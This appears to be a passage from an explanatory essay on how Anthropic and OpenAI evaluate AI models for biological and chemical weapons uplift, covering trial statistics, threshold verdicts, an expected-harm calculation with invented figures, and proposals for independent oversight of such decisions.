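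| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Red-teaming by Deloitte | No fixed limit | Substantially more risk in some parts of the process |

The model stayed on the safe side of most limits, including the one for the trial with people, but Anthropic judged that its result there, 2.53, was too close to the limit of 2.8 to rule the ability out.

The results support that caution. The control group averaged 25% on the rubric and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, a ratio of about 2.5. If the control group had averaged 22%, the ratio would have been about 2.9. With 8 to 10 people per group, a three-point difference could easily be chance. If the 13-point margins Anthropic gives for both averages are standard deviations, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6.

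The upper limit had a worse problem, because no model could have reached the required ratio of 5. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative limit was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the averages, it was also out of reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. The trial could therefore have failed to clear Opus 4, but it couldn't have shown the significant added risk it was partly designed to detect.

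Other evidence suggested a lower risk. Every participant's plan contained a critical failure, and Anthropic considers written plans a much weaker test than real work. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it was not certain the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out.

The safeguards are weak evidence about what Opus 4 could do. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections, even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted practice in running them. It found no reason in its tests of Opus 4 to change the plan, and it reserved the right to drop the protections if they proved unnecessary.

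Ho and Berg asked exactly how Anthropic had reached its conclusion in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a question outsiders could answer only in part. Anyone could run the public questions in LAB-Bench, and other large developers had access to the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic shared the complete assessment with its outside testers but kept some thresholds and results private. It also withheld details of its priority threat models, so readers can't check why 2.8 was acceptable and 5 was not. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is redacted.

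OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. Under OpenAI's framework, a High model needs robust safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The High label is therefore not proof that ChatGPT agent could help a novice make a weapon.

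### Anthropic's verdicts in 2026

By June 2026, the default had changed, and Anthropic said it would place Mythos 5 at CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. The harder decision was about CB-2, the threshold for replacing scarce specialists in work on new weapons.

Some of the evidence pointed towards CB-2. In the crop-disease exercise, two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialists. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but the teams did it in 16 hours. The model also scored above the 90th percentile of 57 human participants at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. That task used unpublished data, so memorisation can't explain the result.

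However, red-teamers found that Mythos 5 had weak ideas of its own, chose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and recovered poorly when they pointed out its errors. It often noticed a scientific flaw in a request but continued anyway. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

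In the same assessment, the company said the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. A model can make a team of specialists much more effective and still be below CB-2, because that threshold is based on whether the model can replace a specialist.

Anthropic's response addressed this concern better than the verdict alone would have. It blocked advanced biology in Fable 5 and offered the full abilities of Mythos 5 only to vetted users. It also warned that a determined and sophisticated state would have a significant chance of obtaining the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Overall, it rated the risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model.

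In September 2026, Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and it reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5. Outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 agreed with the verdict, based on the public evidence, but objected that it depended heavily on the subjective judgements of a few people, with only three experts assessing the model's help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had given outside organisations a version of the model to assess for other dangers, but it disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological dangers. The reviewers could check whether the published reasoning was consistent, but they could not read the conversations on which most of it was based.

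### From uplift to expected harm

A verdict on a threshold doesn't give the size of the risk. For that, an evaluator needs the number of people who would try (N), the gain in each person's chance of success, and the harm that one success would do (H):

added expected harm = N × (p1 − p0) × H

The following figures are invented.

| User | Would try | Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | Deaths per success | Added expected deaths |
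|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Experts | 5 | 10% | 12% | 1.2 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The model makes novices ten times as likely to succeed and experts only 1.2 times as likely, but experts account for 11 times as many added deaths as novices. A headline about a tenfold uplift would draw attention to the group that adds fewer deaths.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a novice's attack kills fewer people than an expert's. If the model also raised the deaths from a novice's successful attack to 10,000, the novices' total would be 9,000, nine times the experts'. A trial that measures only the chance of success would not detect this change.

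A model may also encourage more people to try. If 2,000 novices tried instead of 1,000, with each success still killing 100 people, the expected deaths from novices would rise from 10 without the model to 200 with it, an increase of 190 instead of 90. Safeguards would also change the estimates. A filter that denied the model's help to 90% of novices but only half of experts would cut the table's totals to 9 for novices and 500 for experts, a larger proportional reduction for the group that poses the smaller risk.

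Nobody knows these inputs well. If each of the three is uncertain by a factor of 10 in either direction, and the errors are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 54. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was not sure how uplift in an evaluation translated to the real world, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. The calculation is still worth doing because evaluators can use it to find which assumption they disagree about. For example, two evaluators who accept the same trial may differ only over how many people would try.

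### Novices or experts

Some people who work on biosecurity argue that trials with novices measure the wrong thing. Experts know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they should benefit from a new model first. If developers wait to act until novices succeed in a trial, the model may already have been helping skilled people for a long time. Some past attackers also had expertise. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, included trained scientists, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

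One reply is that novices far outnumber experts. The table has 200 would-be attackers among novices for each one among experts. If experts are instead no more likely than anyone else to attempt an attack, and 10,000 people have a basic science background for each specialist, then for five experts who would try, there are 50,000 novices who would. The added deaths then come to 4,500 from novices and 1,000 from experts.

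Equal willingness is a doubtful assumption, because a violent group can recruit the specialist it needs and a state can employ hundreds. But the reply doesn't depend on exact equality. The argument for experts rests more on timing than on numbers, since an expert trial could give an early warning even if most of the eventual harm came from novices.

The evidence on who benefits first is mixed. In chemistry, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more capability to users with more expertise, although non-experts also gained significantly. In RAND's cybersecurity trial, novices gained more than technical participants on the easiest attack. The warning time may also be short where a model can do the whole job, as when AI agents solved RAND's harder challenges for people who needed no knowledge of the subject.

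Developers should therefore test both groups where they can. Experts differ so much in skill that comparing two small groups of them is unreliable. Instead, each expert can do one task with the model and a similar one without it, in random order.

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 cover people with basic training who want to make known weapons, while OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's CB-2 mostly cover new weapons. Neither company has a threshold for an experienced biologist who wants to make a known weapon and is stuck on one or two steps. Such a biologist may be among the people today's models help most.

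### Who should decide

OpenAI and Anthropic each write the threshold, choose the tests and judge the results for models they also want to sell. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders can reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, staff experts write up the findings and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

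Involving the developer this closely makes sense because it has the helpful-only version of the model, has engineers who know how to elicit the model's best performance, and can act within days. Some of the results are also too dangerous to publish. But these reasons don't require the developer to set the standard its own model must meet.

The history of CB-2 shows why that is awkward. According to *CB Threat Models*, an earlier version of the threshold covered models that could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In May 2026, weeks before its verdict on Mythos 5, Anthropic changed the threshold to require that a model functionally substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

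Mythos 5 might well have met the old threshold's condition on help, given what Anthropic says it could do for expert teams. But that threshold also required the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19, so it isn't clear that the model would have crossed it. The new wording may also describe the danger better. There is no evidence that Anthropic changed the wording to produce a particular verdict, but outsiders can't rule this out. If someone other than Anthropic had approved the change, outsiders would not have this doubt.

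In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, but that its decision process was breaking down and was not on track to get the right answer reliably for later models.

Vaccaro and colleagues complain that developers use incompatible tasks, criteria and reporting, so nobody can compare their results or build on them. A model that OpenAI calls High and one that Anthropic places at CB-1 may therefore differ greatly in ability. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep a secure register where developers record their plans before collecting data, and that independent experts review the methods. A reviewer could catch a mistake like the unreachable limit in the Opus 4 trial, at the latest when the control group's first scores came in.

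Outside assessors would also need the private evidence. The review of Mythos 5.1 recommends giving a third party all the non-public data behind a verdict, answering its follow-up questions, and letting it publish its conclusions. SecureBio has done something similar for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

Testing for nuclear risks provides a precedent for going further. Since February 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration has evaluated Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. The agency has the classified knowledge needed to judge the answers, and it gives Anthropic only high-level results and guidance. Anthropic doesn't publish the results, so the public has to trust the agency, which, unlike Anthropic, doesn't sell models.
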